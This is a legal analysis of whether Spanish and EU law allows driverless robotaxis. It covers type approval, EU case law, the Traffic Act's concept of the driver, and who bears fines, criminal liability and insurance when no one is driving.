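In *Commission v Italy* (February 2009), the Court held that an Italian ban on towing trailers with motorcycles restricted trade in trailers designed for motorcycles, since people have little reason to buy something they are not allowed to use. But it accepted the ban on road safety grounds. Italy did not have to prove that no other measure could have worked, and it was entitled to choose a simple rule that the police could enforce. The EU had not harmonised the safety rules on this point, but it has harmonised the technical requirements for driverless vehicles. The conditions for operating those vehicles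 remain national, so Spain can still rely on the judgment when setting them.

*Mickelsson and Roos*, decided in June 2009, is less favourable to the Spanish Government. Sweden banned jet skis except on general navigation routes and on waters that regional authorities designated. The Court accepted that the ban could be justified on environmental grounds, provided that the authorities were required to designate suitable waters and did so within a reasonable time.

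A robotaxi company could argue by analogy that Spain has had since 2021 to write its rules but has not. Spain could reply that Parliament gave the Government a power but no comparable duty to open roads, that companies can already apply to run tests, and that a mistake with driverless cars could kill people. These are good answers to a demand for immediate and unrestricted access, but they become less convincing each year that the Government neither opens any roads to approved vehicles nor explains why no road is suitable.

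The Court allowed states less discretion in March 2014, when it ruled against Poland and Lithuania for refusing to register cars with the steering wheel on the right. Both countries cited road safety, but the EU's approval rules governed the position of the steering wheel, and less restrictive measures were available. By the same reasoning, Spain could hardly refuse to register an approved robotaxi because it had no steering wheel. It would have to base any restrictions on how and where the vehicle operates.

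Spain may also be able to rely on the Geneva Convention, which it joined 28 years before it entered the European Communities. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects obligations that a member state owed to non-EU countries before accession. If the convention requires a human driver, Spain could invoke this article against a claim that EU law obliges it to admit vehicles without one. But Spain could not rely on the article indefinitely, because it also requires member states to take all appropriate steps to remove incompatibilities between such obligations and EU law.

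On balance, Spain does not have to allow a driverless vehicle on its roads merely because it has EU type approval. It may confine such vehicles to certain areas, require a permit for each service (as Germany does) or demand human oversight, if the conditions are proportionate. A permanent ban with no route to authorisation would be much harder to defend. Since the Court has not ruled on driverless vehicles, a company that wanted to rely on these limits to Spain's powers would probably have to sue, and its fleet could sit idle for years during the litigation.

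### Changes under way

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Approval Regulation and Regulation 2019/2144 as part of a package to simplify rules for the car industry. The proposal's aims include cheaper emissions testing and fewer obstacles for electric vans and small electric cars, according to *Automoción y Movilidad Sostenible* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo. The bulletin's summary does not mention automated driving. Parliament and the Council have to adopt the proposal before it can change either regulation.

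The Commission also consulted between 20 March and 17 April 2026 on a draft delegated act that would update Annex II of the Approval Regulation. The Commission could use a delegated act to lift the 1,500 limit without a full legislative procedure. According to Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, however, this draft mainly concerns brake emissions and battery durability. Based on these two summaries, neither measure would lift the limit for robotaxis. A short summary could omit a technical change to the small-series rules, so a manufacturer planning a large fleet should check the final text of Annex II.

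The UN vehicle forum WP.29 had scheduled a vote on the UN's regulation on automated driving systems for its session of 23 to 26 June 2026, and Awan reported that it adopted the regulation that month. Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations, a new regulation enters into force only after the parties have had six months from formal notification to object, so this one cannot enter into force before late December 2026.

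The UN regulation's requirements resemble the EU's. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo list a safety management system, a safety case, checks on the credibility of simulations, monitoring and reporting in service, and a device that stores driving data. Manufacturers would benefit mainly from wider recognition, since countries that apply a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. In the EU, a manufacturer would still need approval for the whole vehicle, and the small-series limit would apply until the EU changed its annexes.

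### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies only indirectly to the driving software of a robotaxi. It exempts AI safety components in vehicles covered by the Approval Regulation or Regulation 2019/2144 from most of its duties for providers of high-risk AI. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it writes future technical rules under those two regulations. The standards cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the ADS Regulation already has its own rules on several of these. A robotaxi maker therefore doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for its ADS, but later approval rules may set stricter requirements on training data or human oversight. The Act can apply directly to other AI in the car. For example, the provider of a chatbot that answers passengers'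 questions must generally make clear to them that they are talking to a machine.

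## Spain's traffic code applied to a car with no driver

The Traffic Act and the Circulation Regulation address most of their rules to "the driver" (*el conductor*). Annex I of the Traffic Act defines a driver as a person who handles the steering mechanism or is in command of a vehicle ("maneja el mecanismo de dirección o va al mando de un vehículo"). Whether a robotaxi can comply with the code depends largely on whether anyone or anything involved in running it meets this definition.

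### Who can be the driver

Software does not qualify as a driver under Spain's traffic Act because it is not a person. Spanish law treats companies as persons for many purposes, so a robotaxi company could argue that it is in command of its cars. But the Act also requires drivers to do things that a human can do and a company can't. According to the consolidated text in the BOE, drivers must take their own physical and mental condition into account when choosing a speed (Article 21), submit to breath and saliva tests (Article 14), and hold a licence that verifies their ability, knowledge and skill (Article 61).

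A remote driver fits the definition much better. An employee who turns a wheel at a console operates the car's steering, though over a data link, and is in command of it in the ordinary sense. Spanish speakers use *va al mando* for anyone in charge, although the verb literally means "goes" and might suggest someone travelling with the vehicle.

To count as the driver, the remote operator, who assists the ADS without driving, would have to be "in command". The definition's rule for driving lessons gives this reading only limited support. It makes the person in charge of the additional controls the driver, so the instructor is legally the driver even though the pupil steers. By analogy, a remote operator who can order the car to stop could be the driver because they can overrule the software. But the rule is specific to lessons, which suggests that the ordinary test applies to every other car.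 Unlike a remote operator, an instructor also sits beside the pupil with a brake pedal and watches one road. And under the DGT's test rules the remote operator "shall not drive", which would make little sense if the operator were the driver.

So an on-board safety operator is a driver, a remote driver probably is, and a remote operator probably isn't.

### One trip in an empty robotaxi

Suppose the robotaxi built for one district of Madrid leaves its parking space to pick up a passenger. It has EU type approval, but the company has no test authorisation and nobody is driving the car remotely.

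The first obstacle is Article 66, which prohibits any vehicle from circulating without a circulation permit. The BOE's *Ley 18/2021, de 20 de diciembre* (2021) added that the permit of a vehicle with an ADS must state its degree of automation and its operating environment, as set out in regulations. The Government hasn't made those regulations. The DGT could perhaps issue an ordinary permit without these entries, and the company could argue that it should not suffer for the Government's delay. But a court could equally find that the car lacks the permit the Act requires.

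Article 39(3) requires anyone who parks a vehicle to make sure that it cannot start moving in the driver's absence. A parked robotaxi does start moving without a driver when it pulls out. However, the drafters were presumably thinking of cars left on steep streets without the handbrake on, so a court would probably limit the rule to uncontrolled movement.

The licence requirement is a harder problem. Article 61 requires a licence to drive a motor vehicle, and Article 11 obliges the vehicle's registered holder to stop anyone who has never held one from driving it. If the ADS is driving, it has no licence and the company has allowed it to drive. Otherwise nobody is driving, and the company has to explain how the car can lawfully move without a driver.

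A driver's main duties on the road are in Articles 3, 17 and 18 of the Circulation Regulation, which largely repeat Articles 10 and 13 of the Traffic Act. Article 3 requires diligent and careful driving and prohibits negligent or reckless driving. Article 17 requires drivers to be in a position to control their vehicles at all times. Article 18 requires them to maintain their freedom of movement, their field of vision and their permanent attention to driving. A good automated driving system (ADS) serves the purpose of these rules, since it monitors every direction and cannot be distracted by a phone. But the rules bind a driver, and this car has none, so strictly speaking nobody is obeying or breaking them.

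Replacing the ADS with a remote driver would solve that problem but raise another. Article 18(2), in the version the BOE published in June 2026, prohibits drivers from using mobile phones or "any other means or system of communication" while driving, unless they communicate without using their hands or headphones. A remote driver steers by hand through a communication system. Article 18(1) also treats the use of screens with internet access as incompatible with permanent attention, and a remote driver sees the road only on screens. A court would be unlikely to read rules against distraction as banning the equipment that shows the driver the road, but a company would want the text changed rather than rely on that.

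#### A police officer at a junction

Police officers' signals take priority over temporary signs, traffic lights, fixed signs and road markings, in that order (Article 54). Article 143 of the Circulation Regulation sets out what the gestures mean. An arm raised vertically, for example, stops everyone approaching, even if the light is green. The duty to obey signals falls on "the road user", a wider term than "the driver". Software can be trained to recognise a fixed set of gestures, but following an improvised order, such as to drive over the pavement to avoid a fire hose, would probably require a remote operator who can hear the officer.

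Article 59 requires the driver to carry a driving licence, the vehicle's circulation permit and its inspection card, and to show them to an officer on request. The Act accepts digital versions, so the car could display its permit and inspection card on a screen, but it would have no driving licence to show.

#### Picking up the passenger

The code distinguishes between stopping and parking partly by what the driver does. A *parada* (stop) lasts less than two minutes, and the driver may not leave the vehicle. Any other halt is *estacionamiento* (parking), unless traffic, an emergency or a traffic rule forces it. If a robotaxi waits thirty seconds for a passenger, the company running it would call this a stop, because there is no driver to leave the car. But a local police officer could say that an empty car at the kerb is parked, because the definition implies that someone stays with the car,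 ready to move it.

This matters because Article 40 prohibits parking, but not brief stops, in loading bays, in front of marked garage entrances and in double file. A taxi driver can pick people up in a loading bay, but a robotaxi that does the same might be committing an offence each time. The rule's purpose supports the company's case, since an ADS can move the car away at least as promptly as a driver who has stayed in the seat.

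If a robotaxi overstays in a paid parking zone, the council may immobilise it "until the identification of the driver is achieved". Under a literal reading, the council could never release a car that had no driver. The Government repeated this wording in June 2026, in the new Article 156 of the Circulation Regulation.

#### A crash

Suppose the robotaxi then hits a cyclist. Article 51 requires road users who are involved in a crash, witness it or learn of it to help the victims or call for help, prevent further danger and help establish the facts. The ADS can stop, switch on the hazard lights and call the emergency services, and its recordings may establish the facts better than a witness could. Because the article accepts calling for help as an alternative to giving it, the company may be able to meet that duty with a phone call.

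Article 129 of the Circulation Regulation is more demanding, requiring those involved to assess the overall consequences, give the injured the most suitable help, stay until the police arrive if someone is hurt, and identify themselves to the others involved if asked. A driverless car can stay at the scene and display its company's name, but it can't put pressure on a wound. A remote operator who sees the crash on camera has certainly learned of it, but it is doubtful that someone in a control room counts as a "road user". If the car had been carrying a passenger, the passenger would have had the duty to help.

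#### A breakdown on a motorway

Suppose the company has extended the robotaxi's ODD to include the airport motorway, and a sensor fails there. Article 40 prohibits stopping on a motorway outside the designated areas. But an emergency halt is a *detención*, which is legally neither a stop nor parking, so a minimum risk manoeuvre after a sensor failure should be lawful. If the car halts because of rain forecast that morning, the emergency is less obvious, and the company might have to explain why it sent the car out.

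After a breakdown, the driver must mark the vehicle and have it removed as soon as possible (Article 51(2)). The ADS can switch on the hazard lights and the control room can call a tow truck. However, Spanish drivers must also use a V-16, a flashing beacon that someone normally places on the roof by hand.

### Which duties need a person

The table shows who could perform the main duties if nobody were on board. Article numbers refer to the Traffic Act unless otherwise noted.

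| Duty | Article | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right, respect limits, keep a distance, give way | 15, 21–26 | The ADS |
| Leave 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist | 35 | The ADS |
| Signal manoeuvres | 44 | The ADS, but only with lights: a human driver can use an arm if they fail |
| Obey signs, lights and officers | 53–54 | The ADS, with a remote operator for spoken orders |
| Call for help after a crash | 51 | The ADS or a remote operator |
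| Mark and remove a broken-down vehicle | 51 | The ADS in part, then a recovery crew |
| Give the injured direct help | Circulation Regulation, 129 | A person at the scene |
| Hold a driving licence | 61 | A person |
| Take alcohol and drug tests | 14 | A person |

Software could comply with most of the rules on how vehicles move. Some of these rules already have the vehicle as their grammatical subject, such as Article 15, which requires "the vehicle" to keep to the right.

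The licence and the alcohol tests check that a person is fit to drive. They serve no purpose in a car that no human drives, and type approval and certification can do the equivalent job for an ADS. An injured cyclist still needs help when the car has no driver, so a decree on driverless vehicles has to specify who must go to the scene and how quickly.

Remote drivers need their own rules. Article 14 prohibits a driver who is over the alcohol limit from "circulating on the roads". Read literally, that does not cover a drunk employee driving a car from a control room.

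### What Law 18/2021 added

Parliament passed Law 18/2021 mainly to reform the penalty points system, and most of it took effect in March 2022. According to its preamble, technology has produced vehicles that "by their nature go beyond the current regulation", so Spain needs to plan a legal framework for their use on the roads. The law provides only parts of that framework.

The law added Article 5(u), which gives the Interior Ministry its power over automated vehicles and requires the ministry to use that power "in accordance with the Act". According to the report on the bill by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Parliament, the ministry's rules rank only as regulations and must always comply with the statute. The ministry therefore can't use Article 5(u) to exempt anyone from the duty of control in Article 13.

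The Congress added Article 11 bis, on the system holder's duty to report, by amendment. The article doesn't define the system holder. It could be the robotaxi company, the carmaker, the software developer or, for a privately owned car, perhaps even the owner. The Act also refers to the vehicle's registered holder, so the two are presumably not always the same. Only the manufacturer or developer is likely to know exactly what an update has changed, which is a practical reason to place the duty on one of them.

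The most important addition, in letter (k) of the second final provision, is the Government's power to regulate the certification that a vehicle "complies with the rules of the road". Most of those rules are addressed to the driver, but there would be nothing to certify if a car could not obey them through its behaviour, so Parliament must have thought that it could.

Parliament set no deadline for this procedure, although the same law gave the Government one year to regulate how transport companies check their drivers' licences online and 24 months to regulate alcohol and drug testing of professional drivers. The omission looks deliberate, and it makes it hard for a company to argue that the Government has broken the law by waiting.

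Although Parliament planned for automated vehicles, the law also strengthened the duty of control, the rule that causes them most difficulty. It added to Article 75 a specific minor offence for drivers who are not in a position to control their vehicles at all times. Whom the authorities could fine when there is no driver is a separate problem.

### The June 2026 amendments

Neither of the June 2026 decrees authorises driverless vehicles, but both would affect a company that ran them.

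Royal Decree 450/2026 is about traffic data. Under the text published in the BOE, authorities that restrict traffic must now report the restrictions electronically to the National Access Point, a public hub for traffic data. The hub must also be told when roadworks actually begin and end. The preamble mentions automated mobility only when it describes an EU transport strategy from 2020. A robotaxi company would still benefit, because its cars could learn of a closed street before reaching it. The DGT has two years from June 2026 to publish the requirements for exchanging these data.

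One stated aim of Royal Decree 518/2026, in force since 1 October, was to adapt the Circulation Regulation to Law 18/2021 and include some of the implementing rules that the law provided for. The decree includes none on automated driving, probably because the Government was preparing a separate decree.

Some of the new rules will nevertheless require changes to driving software. When passing a vehicle that has stopped because of a breakdown or crash, drivers must now leave at least 1.5 metres and travel at least 20 km/h below the limit. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, our robotaxi would have to pass a broken-down van at no more than 30 km/h. The rule doesn't cover a van that has stopped to make a delivery, so the ADS would have to distinguish the two cases or slow down for both. In towns, motor vehicles must also stay at least five metres behind a cyclist in the same lane.

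The decree also made private ownership of a driverless car slightly harder. An individual without a driving licence who registers a vehicle must now name a licensed "habitual driver". A blind person who bought a self-driving car would therefore have to name somebody else. The rule applies only to individuals, not to companies with fleets.

The way the Government made this change may matter more than the change itself, because it could try to redefine "driver" in the same way. It used a royal decree to amend a statute, rewriting six definitions in Annex I of the Traffic Act, including that of the habitual driver, and adding four. It relied on the second final provision, a list of delegated powers that also includes the certification of automated vehicles. The decree left the definition of "driver" alone. Opponents of changing it by decree would have what seems a strong objection. They would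 argue that a new definition of a cycle lane is a technical update, but that Parliament should decide on a new definition of the driver because it would change who owes most of the duties in the Act.

### Forbidden, unregulated or awaiting rules

There are three plausible views of the present law, and they differ in what Spain would have to change.

On the strictest view, the code forbids driverless vehicles. The Act requires drivers to hold a licence, keep control of the vehicle at all times and maintain permanent attention, and it would be strange if a company could avoid these duties by removing the driver. If this is right, a royal decree cannot authorise driverless cars, because a decree cannot contradict the Act. Parliament would have to amend at least Article 13.

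The weakness of this view is that the Act's rules of conduct never state that a vehicle must have a driver. The Geneva Convention does so expressly, and the drafters of the Spanish rules were able to be just as explicit about animals. Article 50 of the Act allows livestock on the road only in the custody of a person, and Article 17 of the Circulation Regulation prohibits people in charge of animals from letting them wander freely along the road. For cars, the requirement has to be inferred from duties that assume a driver exists. The DGT also authorises tests supervised from outside the vehicle, which it could hardly do by a mere instruction if the statute prohibited them. (The DGT may of course be wrong about its own powers.)

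Article 59 requires prior administrative authorisation for any motor vehicle to circulate, to guarantee that drivers are competent and vehicles are suitable. If no rule explains how a driverless car can obtain full authorisation, the car has to stay off the road. A company might argue that the code does not cover driverless cars and that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit. The preamble to Law 18/2021 gives this argument some support, since it describes automated vehicles as going beyond the existing rules, but driving on public roads is not allowed by default.

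The text best supports the third view, that the Act accepts driverless vehicles in principle but makes their use depend on rules the Government has yet to write. Parliament would not have required their registration details, provided for entries on their permits and authorised a certificate of compliance if it had meant to ban them altogether. Until the Government writes those rules, the effect is the same as a prohibition, except for authorised tests.

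Even on this view, the duty of control in Article 13 remains, and Law 18/2021 does not expressly let the Government waive it. The Government's draft would add Articles 3 bis and 18 bis to the Circulation Regulation and treat the ADS as the driver for certain purposes. As under the Geneva Convention, a decree that kept a human in real control would be easier to defend than this draft. A short amendment to Article 13 would remove the doubt.

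### Why level 3 drivers are also in doubt

A level 3 car avoids most of these problems because it has a licensed driver in the seat, but the driver might not be allowed to use its main feature. A person who can take over when the car signals is arguably "in a position to control" it, as Article 13(1) requires. However, Article 13(2) requires permanent attention to driving, and level 3 is designed to let the driver stop paying attention. Watching a film in a motorway traffic jam would also breach the rule on screens in Article 18(1) of the Circulation Regulation. Article 13(3) lets the Government create exceptions to the bans on phones and headphones as technology advances, but not to the duty of attention in Article 13(2). When the Government rewrote the phone rules in June 2026, it made an exception for intercoms in motorcycle helmets but none for level 3. Type approval of the system certifies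 the car and doesn't change the driver's duties. Article 52 also prohibits advertising that gives drivers an unjustified sense of safety, which could limit how carmakers promote level 3. Until Spain changes these rules, the safe course for someone in a level 3 car is to keep watching the road, as in a level 2 car.

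## Fines, licence points and crimes when no one is driving

A camera in Madrid photographs a robotaxi running a red light. The car is empty, nobody is driving it remotely, and its registered holder is the company that runs the service. Running a red light is a serious offence under Article 76(k) of the Traffic Act. A human driver would lose four licence points and be fined €200, halved if paid within twenty days. The city council would struggle to impose either penalty here because, under the Act, the driver is responsible for moving offences.

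If the robotaxi also hits a cyclist and breaks her leg, someone can be criminally liable without having driven it, because the Criminal Code punishes anyone who injures another person through sufficiently serious negligence.

### Looking for someone to fine

Article 82 of the Traffic Act, in the consolidated text in the BOE (2015), makes whoever commits an offence responsible for it, but adds special rules. Two of these normally apply when a camera catches the car and no officer stops it. If the car's holder has registered a habitual driver, that person is responsible unless they prove that someone else was driving or that the car was stolen. Otherwise, the driver identified by the holder is responsible. A long-term hirer entered in the Vehicle Register takes over the holder's duty to identify the driver, so leasing the robotaxis would only move the problem of identifying a driver to another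 company.

The company has twenty days to identify the driver and must supply a licence number, which it doesn't have. The council could treat this as a failure to identify the driver, a very serious offence. The fine would be €600, three times the original, with no discount for prompt payment. The company would reply that it had answered truthfully and couldn't identify a driver because there wasn't one.

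Car owners have taken disputes about this duty to the Constitutional Court. In one case (BOE, 2013), Madrid fined an owner €301 although she maintained that she had given enough details to locate the driver. In another (BOE, 2015), the owner argued that the city had punished her merely for owning the car. Both cases were about how much an owner must tell the council about a real driver. The robotaxi company has a better argument than either owner, because no further inquiry could produce a name. Naming a control-room employee just to close the file would be unwise, because a false identification is itself an offence and the employee could lose licence points.

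The rule on habitual drivers could make a private owner's relatives liable for fines. If a blind woman names her brother as the licensed habitual driver she is currently required to have, and her car runs a red light with only her on board, the brother is responsible under Article 82. He can't use either of the two defences it lists, because nobody else was driving and nobody had stolen the car. A court would probably still accept proof that he had no part in the offence, but he would have to contest the fine.

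A smaller concern is that robotaxi passengers could be held responsible as rental customers. Article 82 makes the customer responsible when the vehicle comes from a short-term rental company, and Ley 9/2025, as published in the BOE, now classes the shared use of cars through an app within a service area as a form of "hire without driver". A very literal reading of that definition would include robotaxis. However, a court should treat the service as transport, because a robotaxi passenger buys a journey, whereas a rental customer receives a car to drive.

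The holder is responsible for parking offences and unpaid tolls unless it has named a driver, so the company would pay the fine if the robotaxi parked illegally. The holder is also responsible for the vehicle's documents, inspections and state of repair. That might include a dirty or misaligned camera, but a flaw that was in the software from the start is hard to describe as poor upkeep.

### Whether the company ran the red light

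The council's best remaining argument is that the company itself committed the offence. Article 76(k) punishes failing to respect a red light and does not mention a driver. Companies can commit administrative offences under Article 28 of Law 40/2015, the general statute on public authorities. If an automatic valve in a factory releases waste into a river, the authorities can fine the factory's owner, and the council could argue that the same reasoning applies to a car's software.

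However, Article 82 lists the offences for which a holder is responsible, and running a red light is not among them. The list would be largely unnecessary if holders were already responsible for whatever their cars did. The council could respond that it was fining the company for the company's own conduct, since the company controls the software and sent the car out. That reading is reasonable, but a court that interprets penalties strictly might well reject it.

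Even if the court accepted it, the council would have to prove fault. Law 40/2015 allows penalties only for intent or negligence, and Cano Campos (2009), an administrative lawyer, treats culpability as inseparable from the modern concept of a penalty. A photograph is good evidence of fault by a human driver, who either wasn't looking or chose to go, but with a driverless car it proves only that the company's system failed. The council would also need evidence of the company's fault, such as records showing that it knew its cameras missed red lights in low sun.

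The case would be easier if a remote operator had thought the light was stuck and told the car to cross. The operator could then be the author of the offence without being the driver.

Some other offences fit the company better. Operating a vehicle without the required authorisation, or in breach of its conditions, carries a €500 fine, and the holder answers for offences concerning the vehicle's documents. The provincial traffic chief, not the council, would impose this fine, because Article 84 excludes permit offences from municipal powers.

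Article 10(3) also requires the holder to act with the greatest diligence to avoid the risks of using the vehicle. The Act does not list a breach of this general duty as serious, so it is a minor offence with a fine of up to €100. The same limit appears to apply to a system holder that fails to report an update under Article 11 bis. Such a fine would be negligible for a company that extended its cars' ODD to heavy rain without telling the Vehicle Register.

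### Licence points

The DGT gives most licence holders twelve points and deducts points for certain offences. Under Article 65(3) of the Traffic Act, drivers can lose points only for conduct connected with driving a vehicle that requires a licence. The regional government of Andalusia applies the same limit in its coded list of traffic offences, which it publishes for the officers and staff who process fines (Junta de Andalucía, 2025).

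Neither the robotaxi company nor the automated driving system has licence points to lose. A remote driver would lose points like any other driver. A remote operator who approved the crossing could perhaps be fined, but should not lose points, because approving a manoeuvre is not driving.

The points system takes repeat offenders off the road. A driver who ran red lights on three separate days would lose all twelve points and could not obtain a new licence for six months, or three months if they drove for a living. No similar rule would take a robotaxi fleet off the road, even if it ran red lights every day. Yet a single offence by an ADS may be more worrying than one by a person, because every car with the same software might do the same thing at that junction.

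Suspending the vehicles' circulation permits would come closest to replacing the points system. Article 70 makes every permit under the Act conditional on continuing to meet the requirements for granting it. Article 72 provides for suspending a permit during proceedings to withdraw it if leaving it in force would seriously endanger traffic. But the detailed grounds in Article 70 concern drivers' knowledge, skills and fitness, so a decision to stop a fleet would have to rest on the article's general opening sentence or on the separate powers of the type-approval authority.

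### Why Parliament has to name the offender

Article 25.1 of the Constitution prohibits punishing anyone for conduct that was not an offence under the legislation in force when it took place. The Constitutional Court has long required a statute to define at least the core of each administrative offence and its penalty. Article 27 of Law 40/2015 lets regulations add detail, but they may not create new offences or penalties. The article also prohibits applying penalty rules by analogy, so a council may not fine a system holder on the ground that its role resembles a driver's.

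Article 82 of the Traffic Act doesn't mention the system holder, and the Act doesn't define that role. To fine system holders when a car runs a red light, Parliament would have to define who they are and make them liable for offences committed while the ADS is driving. Parliament amended the Act in December 2025 through Ley 9/2025 but didn't change Article 82 or the penalties. The Government's draft decree probably couldn't close any of this gap, because the changes have to come from Parliament.

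Article 28 of Law 40/2015 allows statutes to penalise those who fail to prevent offences by people who depend on them or are connected with them. An ADS is not a person, so Parliament could not simply refer to this article, but it could use it as a model for a duty on companies to prevent offences by their vehicles.

Two offences already in the Act might help in the meantime. An authority could make obeying traffic signals a condition of a robotaxi's permit, so that running a red light would breach the permit and carry a €500 fine. The Act would define the offence, but the authority would decide in each permit what counts as a breach. A court might object that this is the ordinary red-light offence applied to a different offender.

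The other possibility is Article 77(o), which punishes breaches of the rules on industrial activities that directly affect road safety. Fines run from €3,000 to €20,000, a scale better suited to companies. But no such rules exist yet for ADS developers, and it is uncertain whether developing or operating an ADS counts as such an activity. If the Government did introduce such rules, it would need to show that a company could have foreseen that the offence covered its business.

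### The road safety crimes

When a crash injures someone, Article 85 of the Traffic Act requires the administrative authority to inform the courts and send them the police report. The authority also suspends any proceedings for a fine if there are signs of a crime that the state can prosecute on its own initiative. The injured person's compensation follows separate rules and does not require a conviction.

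Most of the Criminal Code's road safety offences require a person who drives:

| Article | Conduct | Who can commit it |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | Driving far above the speed limit, or under the influence of alcohol or drugs | A person driving |
| 380–381 | Reckless driving that endangers others, or shows open disregard for their lives | A person driving |
| 382 bis | Leaving the scene after causing a crash that kills or injures someone | The driver |
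| 383 | Refusing an alcohol or drug test | The driver |
| 384 | Driving without ever having had a licence, or after losing it | A person driving |
| 385 | Creating a serious danger to traffic | Anyone |

A remote driver could commit most of these offences. For example, an employee who steered a car from a console and had never held a licence would risk conviction under Article 384. If nobody is driving, only Article 385 clearly still applies. It covers placing obstacles in the road, interfering with signs and creating a serious danger "by any other means". An engineer who deliberately made the cars ignore red lights might commit this offence. But a careless mistake in the software would not be enough, because the Code punishes negligence only where it expressly says so, and Article 385 has no negligent version.

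Parliament created the offence of leaving the scene in 2019. According to the law's preamble (BOE, 2019), it covers seriously injured victims who are not in the "manifest and grave danger" required for the older crime of failing to assist. The new offence leaves a gap for robotaxis because it applies only to drivers. It would not cover a remote operator who saw the cyclist on the ground and sent the car on its way. The older crime can apply to anyone, including a person who cannot help directly and fails to call for help, but only if the cyclist was helpless and in manifest and grave danger.

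### Negligent injury and homicide

Articles 142 and 152 of the Criminal Code, on negligent homicide and injury, apply to anyone whose negligence causes the harm, not only to drivers. Causing a death through serious negligence carries one to four years in prison. If the same degree of negligence causes a broken leg that needs medical treatment, the penalty is three to six months in prison or a fine. "Less serious" negligence carries only a fine, and lesser carelessness is not a crime.

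Since 2022, the Code has classed negligence as at least "less serious" when a serious traffic offence, such as running a red light, was decisive in causing the harm. Even with the photograph, this rule may not apply if nobody committed the traffic offence in the legal sense. If it does apply, it only grades negligence, and the prosecutor must still prove that a particular person was negligent.

The same reform, Organic Law 11/2022 (BOE, 2022), lets courts investigate a death caused by less serious negligence with a motor vehicle even if the family files no complaint. If the cyclist survives a crash caused by less serious negligence, she must file a complaint herself.

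#### Engineers and managers

Zornoza Somolinos (2016), in *La responsabilidad jurídica de los programadores*, concludes that under existing Spanish law the programmer is solely and absolutely responsible for damage caused by an autonomous agent. That gives victims an obvious defendant, but it doesn't work well in criminal law, because a criminal court has to identify what each defendant did wrong. Dozens of people may have worked on the function that recognises traffic lights. Someone else may also have made the mistake, for example a manager who postponed an update or a technician who fitted a camera badly.

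If the test team had reported that low sun hid red lights from the cameras and a manager released the software anyway, a court could find that manager seriously negligent. If the company had tested the cameras properly in low sun and the failure came from a combination of conditions nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there would probably be no crime, even though the car broke the law.

Type approval would help the defence in the second case but would not guarantee an acquittal in the first, especially if the manager had withheld the test results from the authority. Daunis (2018), in a general study of criminal negligence, considers how far technical rules define the duty of care, and discusses the value of the interests at stake and society's assessment of the risk as criteria for grading negligence. In a robotaxi case, the threat to a cyclist's life could make the negligence more serious,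 but a court might tolerate some risk from a technology that prevented other crashes.

The Code adds a driving ban when someone commits negligent homicide or injury "using" a motor vehicle. This would be hard to apply to an engineer who was at home when the car crashed. Disqualification from the profession, which the Code provides for serious professional negligence, is a more fitting penalty.

#### Remote operators

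Remote operators can be criminally liable for failing to act. Article 11 of the Criminal Code treats an omission as equivalent to causing the harm if the person had a specific legal or contractual duty to act. An operator with such a duty who ignored an alarm could therefore be guilty of negligent injury if someone was hurt as a result.

The operator would have a much stronger defence if several cars had sounded alarms at once. The investigation should then turn to whoever decided how many cars one person could supervise. The operator also could not be expected to prevent the crash if the car ran the red light without sending a request for help and hit the cyclist two seconds later.

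#### The company

*Criminal compliance program y exención de responsabilidad penal* (Macías Espejo, 2020) examines whether companies that make driverless cars could be criminally liable and how compliance programmes might exempt them. Under Article 31 bis of the Criminal Code, an effective programme to prevent crimes can protect a company from conviction.

A more basic obstacle to convicting the company over the cyclist is that Spanish companies can commit only the crimes for which the Code expressly provides corporate liability. Those crimes do not include negligent injury, negligent homicide or the road safety offences. Prosecutors could charge the company with something else, such as false advertising about what its cars can do. Its compliance records would still matter to its staff, because those records might show who was responsible for checking the traffic-light software and who ignored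 a warning.

Convicting an individual could spare the company the original fine. Under Article 85(2) of the Traffic Act, a criminal conviction closes the administrative proceedings without a finding of responsibility. The drafters presumably assumed that the driver would be the only offender, but read literally, the article would also close a case against the company after a court convicted one of its engineers.

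## Who pays after a crash

In Spain, an injured person can claim compensation without waiting for a fine or a conviction, and the vehicle's insurer normally pays. The main rules, in Royal Legislative Decree 8/2004 (the Motor Liability Act), protect victims well when a person was driving. If a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, a court would probably make the insurer pay too, but the insurer could object that the Act makes "the driver" liable and that there was no driver.

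### Liability without fault

Article 1 of the Act makes drivers liable for injuries because vehicles in traffic create a risk. The victim does not have to prove that the driver was at fault. Drivers escape liability only by proving that the victim alone was at fault, or that the cause was force majeure unconnected with the driving or how the vehicle worked. Defects and broken parts do not count as force majeure. A driver whose brakes fail must therefore compensate anyone injured as a result, and the same reasoning applies to faulty software.

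For property damage, the Act refers to the ordinary rules of the Civil Code, which generally require fault. If a robotaxi breaks a shop window, the shopkeeper will have to argue that somebody was careless.

An owner who was not driving can also be liable. A rule reproduced in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Documentos comparativos y texto derogado* (2024) makes owners liable for damage caused by a driver for whom they are responsible under the Civil Code, as employers are for their employees, unless they prove that they took all due care to prevent the damage. A robotaxi company would therefore normally be liable for damage caused by a remote driver it employs. If an on-board safety operator is the driver, the operator is personally liable for injuries even without fault, although the car's insurance covers this. The doubts about liability that Hombrados reported in the Madrid trials should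 therefore be smaller while those cars carry an operator.

The owner must insure every vehicle. The compulsory policy covers up to €70 million per accident for injuries, however many victims there are, and €15 million for property.

### What Law 5/2025 changed

Parliament reformed the Act in July 2025 to implement an EU directive on motor insurance. Neither the preamble of the reform, BOE's *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio* (2025), nor its new articles on liability and insurance mention automated driving. But Parliament changed two concepts in ways that matter to driverless vehicles. Busto Lago (2025) points out in *La reforma de la responsabilidad civil y seguro en la circulación* that these concepts determine when the Act applies.

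The first concept, the motor vehicle, now includes any land vehicle that does not run on rails, moves under mechanical power alone and can exceed 25 km/h. For vehicles heavier than 25 kg, the threshold is 14 km/h. The owner of a driverless shuttle limited to 20 km/h must therefore insure it, even though it is too slow for EU type approval as a car or bus.

Parliament also stopped limiting the insurance requirement to motor vehicles with official authorisation to circulate. A company that sent out a robotaxi without a circulation permit would therefore still need insurance. If it had none, victims could claim from the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, the public body that acts as a guarantee fund.

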